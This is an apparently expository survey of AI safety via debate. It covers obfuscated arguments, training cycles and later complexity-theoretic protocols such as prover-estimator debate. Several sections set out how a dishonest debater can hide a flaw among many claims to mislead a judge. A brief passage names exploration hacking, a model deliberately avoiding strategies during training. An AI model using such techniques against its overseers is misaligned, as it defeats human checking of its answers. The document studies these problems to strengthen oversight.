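A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute ε for a hard question, because it depends on how well the best possible reply would do. For counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, finding that reply takes about 10³⁰ steps. Suppose Alice states a false count, Bob guesses, and neither has the computing power to do better. No strategy Bob could carry out would improve his results, so the pair looks like an equilibrium. But ε is measured against the best possible reply, so it is nearly 1, and the judge is nearly always wrong.

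In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest a partial test in which the developer trains Bob further while keeping Alice's strategy fixed, then checks whether her reward falls. If it does, ε was at least as large as the fall. If it doesn't, the developer learns only that this round of training found no better reply. They propose the test as a check for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They acknowledge that no one yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't doing this.

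Theorists who study how players reach equilibria face the same obstacle. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, measure a player's regret, meaning how much more it would have won over many rounds with the best single choice in hindsight. If both players keep their average regret low, their average play approaches a form of equilibrium. But a player choosing among all N possible sentences can't list them, and no efficient algorithm keeps regret low in general. Even with a black box that returns the exact best reply to the opponent's past play, regret can still grow with √N.

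The method works if the black box can also find the best reply after random noise is added to the payoffs. Total regret over T rounds then grows as √(T ln N). For 200-bit statements, ln N is about 139, so reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes roughly 1.4 million rounds, ignoring a constant factor. A computer can feasibly run that many rounds, but each one calls a black box that does the work of an unbounded debater.

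Training also controls only the average of ε over many questions. If that average is 1% and hard questions make up 5% of the total, the judge could be wrong on 20% of the hard ones and right on everything else. If hard questions make up only 1%, the judge could be wrong on all of them. This matters because people would use debate mainly for questions they find hard. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument limits only the proportion of mistakes, so they apply it to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

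### When Bob knows that Alice is wrong but not where

So far Bob has lost because he made mistakes or had to guess. He can also lose when he knows that Alice's conclusion is false. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a more general version, the obfuscated argument. This is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available, even if both know that it has one.

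Barnes came across the problem while playing both sides of a practice debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Any sound argument for a difference would therefore have to include friction or some other energy loss. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt water further. Her argument didn't include friction, so as the honest debater she was fairly sure it was wrong, but she couldn't tell which step failed.

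A judge might still have sided with her because the perpetual motion argument is simpler. But the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments, when debate is meant to narrow the dispute to one small claim. Barnes and colleagues expected the narrowing to work better in fields the judge doesn't understand.

The problem also arises in pure mathematics when someone can prove that an object exists without finding it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and recovering those primes is impractical. A much faster test shows that the number isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and supports this by stating that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X other than itself. She chooses X so that both statements look equally plausible. Bob knows that at least one is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range and find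 the smaller factor after about a thousand answers. He can't factor the number, so he has to guess in each round, and almost certainly ends up disputing a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge. Bob can offer a proof that the fast test is reliable. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't find, but a judge might accept that such a mistake would be much easier to find than a prime factor. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned about fields in which the judge has no idea how hard a flaw should be to find.

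### Spreading a small error thinly

Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting debate in which Alice doesn't know where her own errors are. Both debaters can count exactly in small ranges, but they have only a heuristic for estimating the count in larger ones. The exception is one very large range, for which they know the exact total. Alice claims slightly more than that total.

1. She uses the heuristic to estimate the count for each half.
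2. She works out how far the two estimates fall short of her claim.
3. She adds half of the shortfall to each estimate, so that the two counts add up to her claim.
4. Bob has only the same heuristic, so he can't tell which half is worse and picks one at random.

On average, each half contains half of the excess. If the range consists of 1,024 blocks small enough to count exactly, and Alice's total is 8 too high, the excess shrinks as follows.

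| Random choices by Bob | Blocks still in dispute | Average excess in Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/128 |

The last row means that Alice's count for the final block is usually exactly right and is too high in roughly one debate out of 128, since a count of whole objects can't be off by 1/128. In general, each random choice discards half of the errors in her argument, so if it contains about k errors, Bob will probably find none after well over log₂ k choices.

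Alice needs a very accurate heuristic for this. If its estimates are usually off by several even for the smallest ranges it covers, most of her counts are false, and Bob can expose one whichever ranges he challenges. But if Alice claimed the true total, she would have to estimate the halves in the same way, and Bob could expose her then too. The verdict would depend on the quality of the heuristic much more than on whether the total was true.

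### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how easily Alice can build an obfuscated argument. Let F be the false claim she has to defend, and let A be a statement whose truth neither debater can work out, such as that the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even. Alice claims both A and A → F (A implies F). Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. She then defends A with a second unknown statement, B, and A → F with a third, C. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false.

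| Case | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B → A |
| A is false, B is false | (B → A) → A |
| A is true, C is true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

If each unknown statement is as likely to be true as false, the four cases are equally likely and Bob has one chance in four. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

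A judge would probably distrust an argument about the digits of π, so in ordinary language Alice has to be subtler. She looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about even odds of being true if her answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends it with another subclaim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

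Bob can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much, because ten random checks find nothing wrong with a correct argument and miss a single flaw among 1,024 claims 99% of the time.

The judge therefore needs a rule for cases where Bob insists there is a flaw but can't locate it. If Alice wins such cases, she can win with obfuscated arguments. If she loses them, Bob can defeat any long true argument just by expressing doubt. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem either, because a debater who expects to lose can always avoid losing by making the argument longer. In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that debate would be unusable if it kept ending in draws.

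The difference between the debaters' stated probabilities can also be too small for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest argument about physics that had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the points where the argument ended, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

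How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. Theorists already knew that bounded debaters might face impossible searches. Barnes and Christiano added the claim that people debating in ordinary language could often create such searches on purpose, and they believed this was possible for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and judged by eye that the method would work. A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was "Not systematically".

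### Why equal ability does not help

Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be about equally strong, so that Alice couldn't tell lies that Bob was too weak to refute. Self-play achieves this. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's earlier internal activations, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute."

An obfuscated argument can work even when Alice is no stronger than Bob and hides nothing from him. Bob already knows that her conclusion is false, but he can't find the flaw by reading her activations, because she doesn't know where it is either. Cross-examination would keep her claims consistent, but Bob would still have to find the false one.

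The two debaters are equally able, but Bob's task is harder. In the logic example, each extra level requires two more statements from Alice, because she has to defend only the claim that Bob disputes, but it doubles the number of places where the flaw could be. If a developer makes both debaters a thousand times faster, Alice can cancel Bob's gain by adding ten levels.

Li and colleagues similarly point out that in the PSPACE theorem, finding the subproblem that Alice got wrong may be far harder than creating the subproblems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the same imbalance and proposes a protocol to reduce it.

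### What people tried at the time

Obfuscated arguments tend to be long, to depend on every step being right, and to differ from the reasons that led the debater to the answer. One idea was to teach judges to recognise this style, but honest arguments often have all of these features too. An expert may reach an answer through intuition, and then have to replace the intuition with many explicit steps so that a layperson can follow.

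Bob could also argue that Alice's approach is itself suspicious. In mechanics, he might say that an argument about energy would be simpler than one about forces. A reader of the post suggested holding a debate on whether an approach is suspicious, and someone replied that this was the obvious next step. But Bob's objection may rest on a sense, gained from solving many similar problems, that Alice's approach will get messy. He can't easily prove that to someone who has solved none.

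The rules that Barnes and Christiano had developed by then included other devices, which they had designed for different problems:

- **Payments.** A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next, and recovers the cost by exposing a flaw. This rewards Bob if he knows where the flaw is. If he doesn't, he keeps paying and usually finds nothing.
- **Scores for probabilities.** Debaters state how likely each claim is to be true, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. This is fair on average, but when only one claim in 1,024 is false, an overconfident Alice scores slightly better than Bob in nearly every debate and loses heavily in the rare one that reaches the flaw.
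- **Conditional answers.** Bob can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is, Alice's other claim must be false. This lets him express what he knows about a pair of claims, but it doesn't tell him which one to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose a flaw. The argument has to be small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. For example, if an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, 50 random checks would miss every error in a failed argument only about 0.5% of the time. Random checks can easily miss the flaw in a proof that fails with one bad step.

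They suggested that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking the proof and has a small chance of being wrong. A simple debate is enough to reach MA. A reader suggested that both sides could write out their whole arguments in advance and then quote each other's contradictions. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down, which limits the method to MA.

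Debate is particularly weak when a system knows something only because it has seen a lot of data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model came to rely on because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a halving debate, Alice would state how well it worked on each half of the training data, and Bob would dispute one of the figures. Neither is likely to remember these figures, since an efficient learner doesn't store the results that led it to adopt a rule. Barnes thought this kind of knowledge needed a completely different method rather than a change to the rules of debate.

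The problem was still open five years later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as an area of active research, and Buhl and colleagues list the absence of obfuscated arguments among the assumptions of their safety argument.

### Does training stay near honest play?

Irving and colleagues accepted in 2018 that optimal play is "unachievable for any practical system". They hoped that debaters close to optimal would both try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument but not deliberately mislead the judge, though they called this "far from a solid argument".

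They also worried that training might not stay near the optimum once it got there. They described a possible cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and learn to point out flaws along the way.
2. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them.
3. One debater goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The cycle is possible because self-play rewards only the replies that debaters actually give. An optimal Bob must be able to refute every lie. But if Alice has stopped lying, a Bob who has lost that ability wins just as often as one who still has it, so training doesn't reward keeping it.

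Developers can train each debater against a pool of older versions of its opponent, some of which still lie. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, trained against a pool of its own older versions, though later versions of AlphaGo did well without one. Irving and colleagues noted that a pool isn't guaranteed to prevent cycles, and they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on optimal play.

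Low regret doesn't rule out cycles either, because it concerns the average over all rounds. A player who goes through rock, paper and scissors in order plays each a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium on average, but the next move is always predictable. Similarly, a developer who deploys the latest version of a debater could get one that is in a lying phase, even if the average over training looks honest.

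A lying phase ends when Bob relearns how to refute the lie, which he can do only if he sometimes finds the refutation. If an obfuscated argument has 1,024 claims and Bob guesses which one is flawed, he wins about one debate in 1,024. The flaw is in a different place each time, so he learns little from a win that he could use in the next debate.

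## Which later theorems allow for limited debaters, and what do they assume?

The PSPACE theorem needs unbounded debaters because the honest debater may have to search an exponentially large argument for its flaw. Theorems since 2023 let the honest debater win with much less computation, but they cover fewer problems. They restrict debate either to arguments that a debater can write out in full, or to arguments that a few errors can't overturn.

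### Computations short enough to check

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gave the earliest of these guarantees. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the honest debater. The honest debater must be able to win within its time limit against every possible opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. This formalizes the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

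In the simplest protocol, described in the discussion of cross-examination, Alice writes out a computation of T steps, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater in either role runs the computation once. An honest Bob then compares his record with Alice's until the two differ. A false record must contain a first wrong step, so Bob finds it by doing the computation correctly, however long Alice spent designing her lie.

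Each honest debater's work grows as T log T, where the log factor comes from keeping track of positions in memory. For a million steps, this is about 20 million operations, ignoring a constant factor. The judge consults a person at most a fixed number of times, however large T is. Without cross-examination, the debaters can play the halving debate with the same amount of work, but the judge then has to read about log T complete configurations, so the judge's work also grows with the memory the computation uses.

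The theorem covers computations whose complete record is short enough to write down and whose steps a person could check, given enough time. Some steps can be questions of human judgement. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice carries out the plan and records why she kept or dropped each study. If Bob objects to one exclusion, human raters need to look only at that study.

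Alice can also propose the plan herself and justify it. In that version, the theorem accounts for the work of checking her plan but not of finding it, because the honest debaters receive the plan as part of their input.

Both debaters also need to know what a person would say about every study. In the formal model, they can query the same oracle as the judge, which in practice means they must predict human judgements accurately. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and leaves open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

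### When human raters disagree

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the paper also covers oracles that answer at random with fixed probabilities. It uses the protocol described earlier for random processes, and the judge checks a disputed probability by asking many raters. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

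Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most Kδ. The number of questions for human raters grows as K².

This condition excludes some of the tasks that motivated the paper, such as checking a long contract in which one misplaced comma could be costly. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, all of which must be acceptable. If raters are certain to approve each passage, the contract passes, but if the approval rate for each passage falls to 99.99%, the chance that they all pass falls to about 37%. A change of 0.0001 in the approval rate for each passage therefore changes the contract's chance of passing by 0.63, so K is at least 6,300 and K² is about 40 million. Asking about every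 passage would take fewer questions. In general, the theorem saves questions only if K grows more slowly than √T. If raters always agree, the simpler protocol applies and K doesn't matter.

With the constants in the published proof, the judge samples a disputed step 192 × 150² × ln 100 times, or about 20 million, even when K is 1. The proof only requires that this number not grow with T, and a more careful proof might need far fewer samples.

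### When the full record is too long

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, responds to the objection that some AI computations can't be broken into steps that people can judge. It argues that human judgement is itself a computation, so translating an AI system's reasoning into steps people can check should lengthen it by at most a polynomial factor. This argument assumes the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held assumption that a standard model of a computer can simulate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown.

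But a polynomial factor can still be too large. Suppose a model solves a problem in a million steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and justifying each step takes another million steps that a person could check. The full record then has 10¹² steps, while a two-stage debate would need only two million. Alice would write down the million shortcut steps, Bob would dispute one, and she would write out its justification. However, Bob may not know which shortcut step is wrong, and Alice may not know either, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

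The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem her argument relies on. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can expose a wrong one. A reader objected that Alice could say she didn't know. The reply was that this would count against her only if the two problems were similarly hard, and that nobody knew how to formalise that usefully.

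For some problems, Bob can't produce a test question with a known answer. The post's example is a proof-of-work puzzle, which asks for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a particular kind of output. It is hard to create even one such puzzle along with its solution.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first posted in June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob state how likely Alice's subclaims are to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

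1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
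4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the judge works out whether the claim would hold in that case. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person's verdict replaces the random draw.

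In the obfuscated argument with four claims from the previous section, exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it probability 0. He then says that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination he allows contains a false claim, so the draw always agrees with his probability of 0 and Alice gains nothing.

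Bob has now committed to a probability of 3/4 for each claim. If Alice picks one and says that 3/4 is too low, she gains 1/4 when the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 3/4 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 3/4 is too high. She could do better if she knew where the flaw was, but then Bob could learn it too, because the theorem allows him to consult copies of her. So when neither side can find the flaw, Alice gains nothing on average, whereas under the original rules she won.

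### Why Alice's argument has to be stable

The same tactic would let a dishonest Bob defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true. Bob gives the claim probability 0 and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His probability for the claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but he gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is wrong by only 10 points, so Alice can't gain much by challenging any of them.

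Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be ρ-stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for any ε and any correlation between the errors. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If it needs only more than half of them, and all ten are true, five answers must be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 10/5 = 2.

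The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 2 and Bob's probability for a true claim is 40 points too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, they contradict his earlier figure and Alice collects the difference. To avoid this, he has to be wrong about at least one subclaim by at least 20 points. The stakes have doubled by then, so an error of 20 points loses him as much as the original 40 would have. He can keep passing the error down to the next level, but at the last level a person judges the claims, which exposes it.

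The original published definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's probability on its own.

Stability is needed only for true claims to win. If Alice knows the correct answer but can defend it only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects her argument on average, because it can't distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one. This is a serious restriction for mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a debate could leave mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

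### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument with d levels, her expected payoff against any Bob is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, with the last round's stake set to 1. If she often answers wrongly, some Bob can keep her average payoff below roughly that amount times her share of correct answers. Training that raises her payoff therefore pushes her towards correct answers.

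This guarantee holds on average over many questions. In the four-claim example, Alice will sometimes pick the false claim by luck, say that Bob's probability is too high, and gain 3/4. Her payoff in one debate is therefore weak evidence about whether she was right.

The equilibrium concept also changes to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Here Alice commits first, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers in a complicated way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

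In every sufficiently accurate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The conditions are very strict. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but it assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim on all but 0.01/4⁶ of the questions, or about 2.4 in a million, and that her arguments are stable equally often. The equilibrium must also be accurate enough that neither side could gain more than about 2.4 millionths by changing strategy.

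Brown-Cohen and colleagues' description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's holds only asymptotically. Their bound on the size of the circuit for his strategy grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where η is the allowed error in the payoffs and n is the length of the question. Each gate in this circuit may consult Alice. With ten subclaims per level, ρ = 2, ten levels and ε = 1%, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁰ before multiplying by n and d². The tree has only 10¹⁰ claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take less work. Each extra level multiplies the number of bottom claims by ten and the bound by roughly four, so the bound falls below the work of exhaustive checking only in much deeper trees. These are upper bounds, and a real Bob might need much less.

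The proof shows that this Bob exists, but not how to find him. It starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If Alice can, on average, tell combinations drawn with these probabilities from the correct answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, she can no longer tell them apart. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which a bounded debater doesn't have, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the procedure "cannot be run". Training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way.

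Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment there, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She is probably right, because the theorem excludes the arguments whose hidden flaws are hardest to find. Its contribution is a precise condition under which a debate doesn't need to find the hidden flaws.

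### Checking subclaims at random

Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen studied the same class of problems in another 2026 paper. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the truth of a claim depends on its subclaims, and her answers must support her claim.
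3. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it until they have gone through d levels.
5. A person checks the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her about it.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 600 published papers support some conclusion, and lists 400 that she says do. If the majority claim is false, at most 300 support it, so at least 100 of the papers on her list don't. If Bob picks a paper from the list at random, he has at least a 100/400 = 1/4 chance of choosing one that doesn't support the conclusion.

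The sensitivity ρ is one divided by this chance. It depends on how large a majority Alice claims.

| Papers Alice counts in favour, out of 600 | Errors among them if her claim is false | Bob's chance of picking an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | At least 300 | At least 1/2 | 2 |
| 400 | At least 100 | At least 1/4 | 4 |
| 360 | At least 60 | At least 1/6 | 6 |
| 306 | At least 6 | At least 1/51 | 51 |
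| 301 | At least 1 | At least 1/301 | 301 |

Some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a drug works if the original trial was sound and at least one of two replications succeeded, and Alice claims that the trial was sound and both replications succeeded. An error about the trial is enough to overturn her conclusion, whereas an error about only one replication is not. Bob should therefore check the trial half the time and each replication a quarter of the time. If her conclusion is false, he then has at least an even chance of checking a false subclaim.

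In general, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. Complexity theorists call this sum fractional block sensitivity, and it is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable in the prover-estimator sense. The robustness condition that Chen, Kalai and Xi used for a single prover is similar, but gives all answers equal weight.

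### From one level to many

Suppose Alice's claim at some level is false. If all her answers about the subclaims were correct, they would show that it was false, so some must be wrong. Correcting them would overturn her conclusion, so they have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level. After d levels, the person receives a false claim with probability at least

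(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. If the debaters hold N independent debates, the chance that Alice wins all of them with a false answer is at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ᴺ, which is less than exp(−N/ρᵈ). Setting N = cρᵈ ln n, for a constant c, makes this chance less than 1/nᶜ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one debate out of 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it 99% of the time. If every claim in the tree has 600 subclaims, there are about 8 × 10¹³ claims at the bottom, so this is far less work than checking them all. But a person still has to answer one question per debate, or about 4,700 in total.

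Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together well enough to calculate his weights. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, or anything about the papers. An honest Alice needs more ability, because she has to find a suitable way to split each claim and answer every subclaim correctly. In a debate, she does about d times the work of splitting one claim and answering its q subclaims.

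The protocol doesn't help with the original halving debate. Both halves of a claim must be true there, so ρ is 2 and Bob's best random choice is a coin toss. Over 100 rounds he wins with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as the Bob who couldn't count primes. For a fixed ρ, the number of debates stays polynomial only if the tree's depth grows no faster than log n, so the theorem doesn't cover all of PSPACE.

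### A stronger guarantee for each question

The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over questions, whereas this one holds in the worst case. For every question Alice answers wrongly, Bob has at least the stated chance of catching her, even if she has unlimited computing power. Bob can also use the same sampling rule whatever Alice's strategy, so he doesn't have to learn a new reply when it changes.

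Li and colleagues say that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither could do better whatever the other did. This is exactly true for Alice, whose honest play wins with certainty if she can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. It is only approximately true for Bob. If he knew where Alice's flaw was, he would do better in a single debate by going straight to it than by choosing at random. But after enough repetitions, random choice catches almost every wrong answer, so he could gain little by playing differently.

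They expect this to make training more stable than aiming for a Stackelberg equilibrium. That is plausible, because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other's changes of strategy. But a wrong answer still survives most single debates when ρᵈ is large, so the training signal may be weak unless the developer runs many debates for each question.

### Can another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Their lower bound applies when every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. Any method that decides correctly with probability 1 − ε, with ε < 1/2, must then make at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries to human judgement. With ρ = 4, d = 5 levels and 99% reliability, this is about 1,000 queries, compared with 4,700 debates in the protocol.

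The proof compares two possible people whose answers differ only on a set of questions that changes the final conclusion. For any method that makes m queries, one can choose this set so that the method queries at least one question in it with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If the method queries none of them, it can't distinguish the two people, so it must be wrong about one of them. The bound holds even if the method has access to the entire tree and help from an honest Bob.

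The count includes Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the questions a person answers, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound. It can settle the same question with only one human answer, but the debaters have to work through all qᵈ claims at the bottom of the tree.

A better protocol would have to avoid one of the assumptions behind the bound. The bound lets Alice use any strategy, so Li and colleagues suggest exploiting the limits on her computing power. The proof of IP = PSPACE shows how much a judge could gain by reading code instead of treating it as a black box, but they consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in the same way. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

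### Saving the judge's time instead of the debaters'

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead reduce the amount a judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly under optimal play. The transcript can be any length.

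They prove that about log n bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus advice, a polynomial-length string that helps with all questions of a given length. That log n bits are enough for these problems follows from the earlier protocol, in which Bob points to one faulty step of the judge's own computation. For the converse, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ different places over all possible values of those bits. A polynomial-length table can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and the debaters can skip any round the judge never reads.

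The same counting argument shows that if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n readings, because the judge must be able to look at any of those bits. For example, to decide whether a string of a million bits contains an even number of ones, the judge must read at least 20 bits. About four million simple logic gates can compute the answer, so the protocol needs at most 25 readings. A judge who tosses coins and accepts an error rate of one in three would need at most about three fewer readings.

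In this example the debaters also do little work, because they only have to evaluate four million gates. For harder problems in PSPACE, the judge still reads very little, but the debaters may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power throughout and leave limited debaters as an open problem.

The table compares these results with the original theorem. In the last three columns, an "error-free" judge is one whose answers are correct by definition in the theorem.

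| Result | Debaters' power | Equilibrium concept | Problems covered | Judge | Still taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Both unbounded | Optimal play | PSPACE | Error-free, polynomial time | The honest debater finds every winning move |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Honest side polynomial, liar unbounded | A strategy for the honest side that works against any opponent | Computations with a polynomial-length record that a person could check | Error-free, or random with a limited effect on the result | Debaters predict human judgement accurately, and someone supplies any solution that is hard to find |
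| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Bob polynomially stronger than Alice | Approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice first | Problems with stable arguments and few subclaims per level | Error-free on the last subclaim | Alice can answer nearly every subclaim, and training finds a suitable Bob |
| Random checks (2026) | Honest Alice can answer every subclaim, Bob can analyse her argument, liar unbounded | Dominant strategies, approximately for Bob | Problems with stable arguments, in shallow trees | Error-free on the last subclaim | A stable argument exists, and there is time for about ρᵈ log n debates |
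| Debate query complexity (February 2026) | Both unbounded | Optimal play | PSPACE/poly | Error-free, reads about log n bits | The honest debater finds every winning move and every faulty step |

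## Are the complexity results evidence that debate works?

Every theorem about debate has the form "if the debaters play in a certain way, the verdict is right". Whether such a theorem is evidence about real AI systems depends on how close trained debaters come to playing that way. People who cite the PSPACE theorem don't always mention the condition, and some state it wrongly.

### How people have cited the PSPACE theorem

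Irving and colleagues mostly state the conditions on their result. Their abstract says that debate reaches PSPACE "with optimal play", they call the results "analogies only" soon after the theorem, and they introduce their experiments by describing PSPACE as the theoretical limit for debaters with infinite computing power. But one sentence in their introduction omits these conditions, saying that the complexity version of debate can answer any PSPACE question with polynomial-time judges, "corresponding to aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". Calling the agents "aligned" goes beyond the theorem, in which both debaters only want to win and one always argues for the wrong answer.

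In their write-up of their 2019 research, Barnes and colleagues gave the PSPACE result as a reason for optimism. They had hoped that a short debate could replace an exponentially large argument. By December 2020, obfuscated arguments had led them to hope only that debate between polynomial-time debaters could reach the much smaller class MA. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, which doesn't cover polynomial-time debaters.

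The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI alignment through debate with Geoffrey Irving* introduced a wider audience to the idea that debate's properties "may make it a powerful truth seeking process". Its introduction describes a two-player, zero-sum game with perfect information, but says only that the debate is "optimized", which could mean anything from a little training to perfect play.

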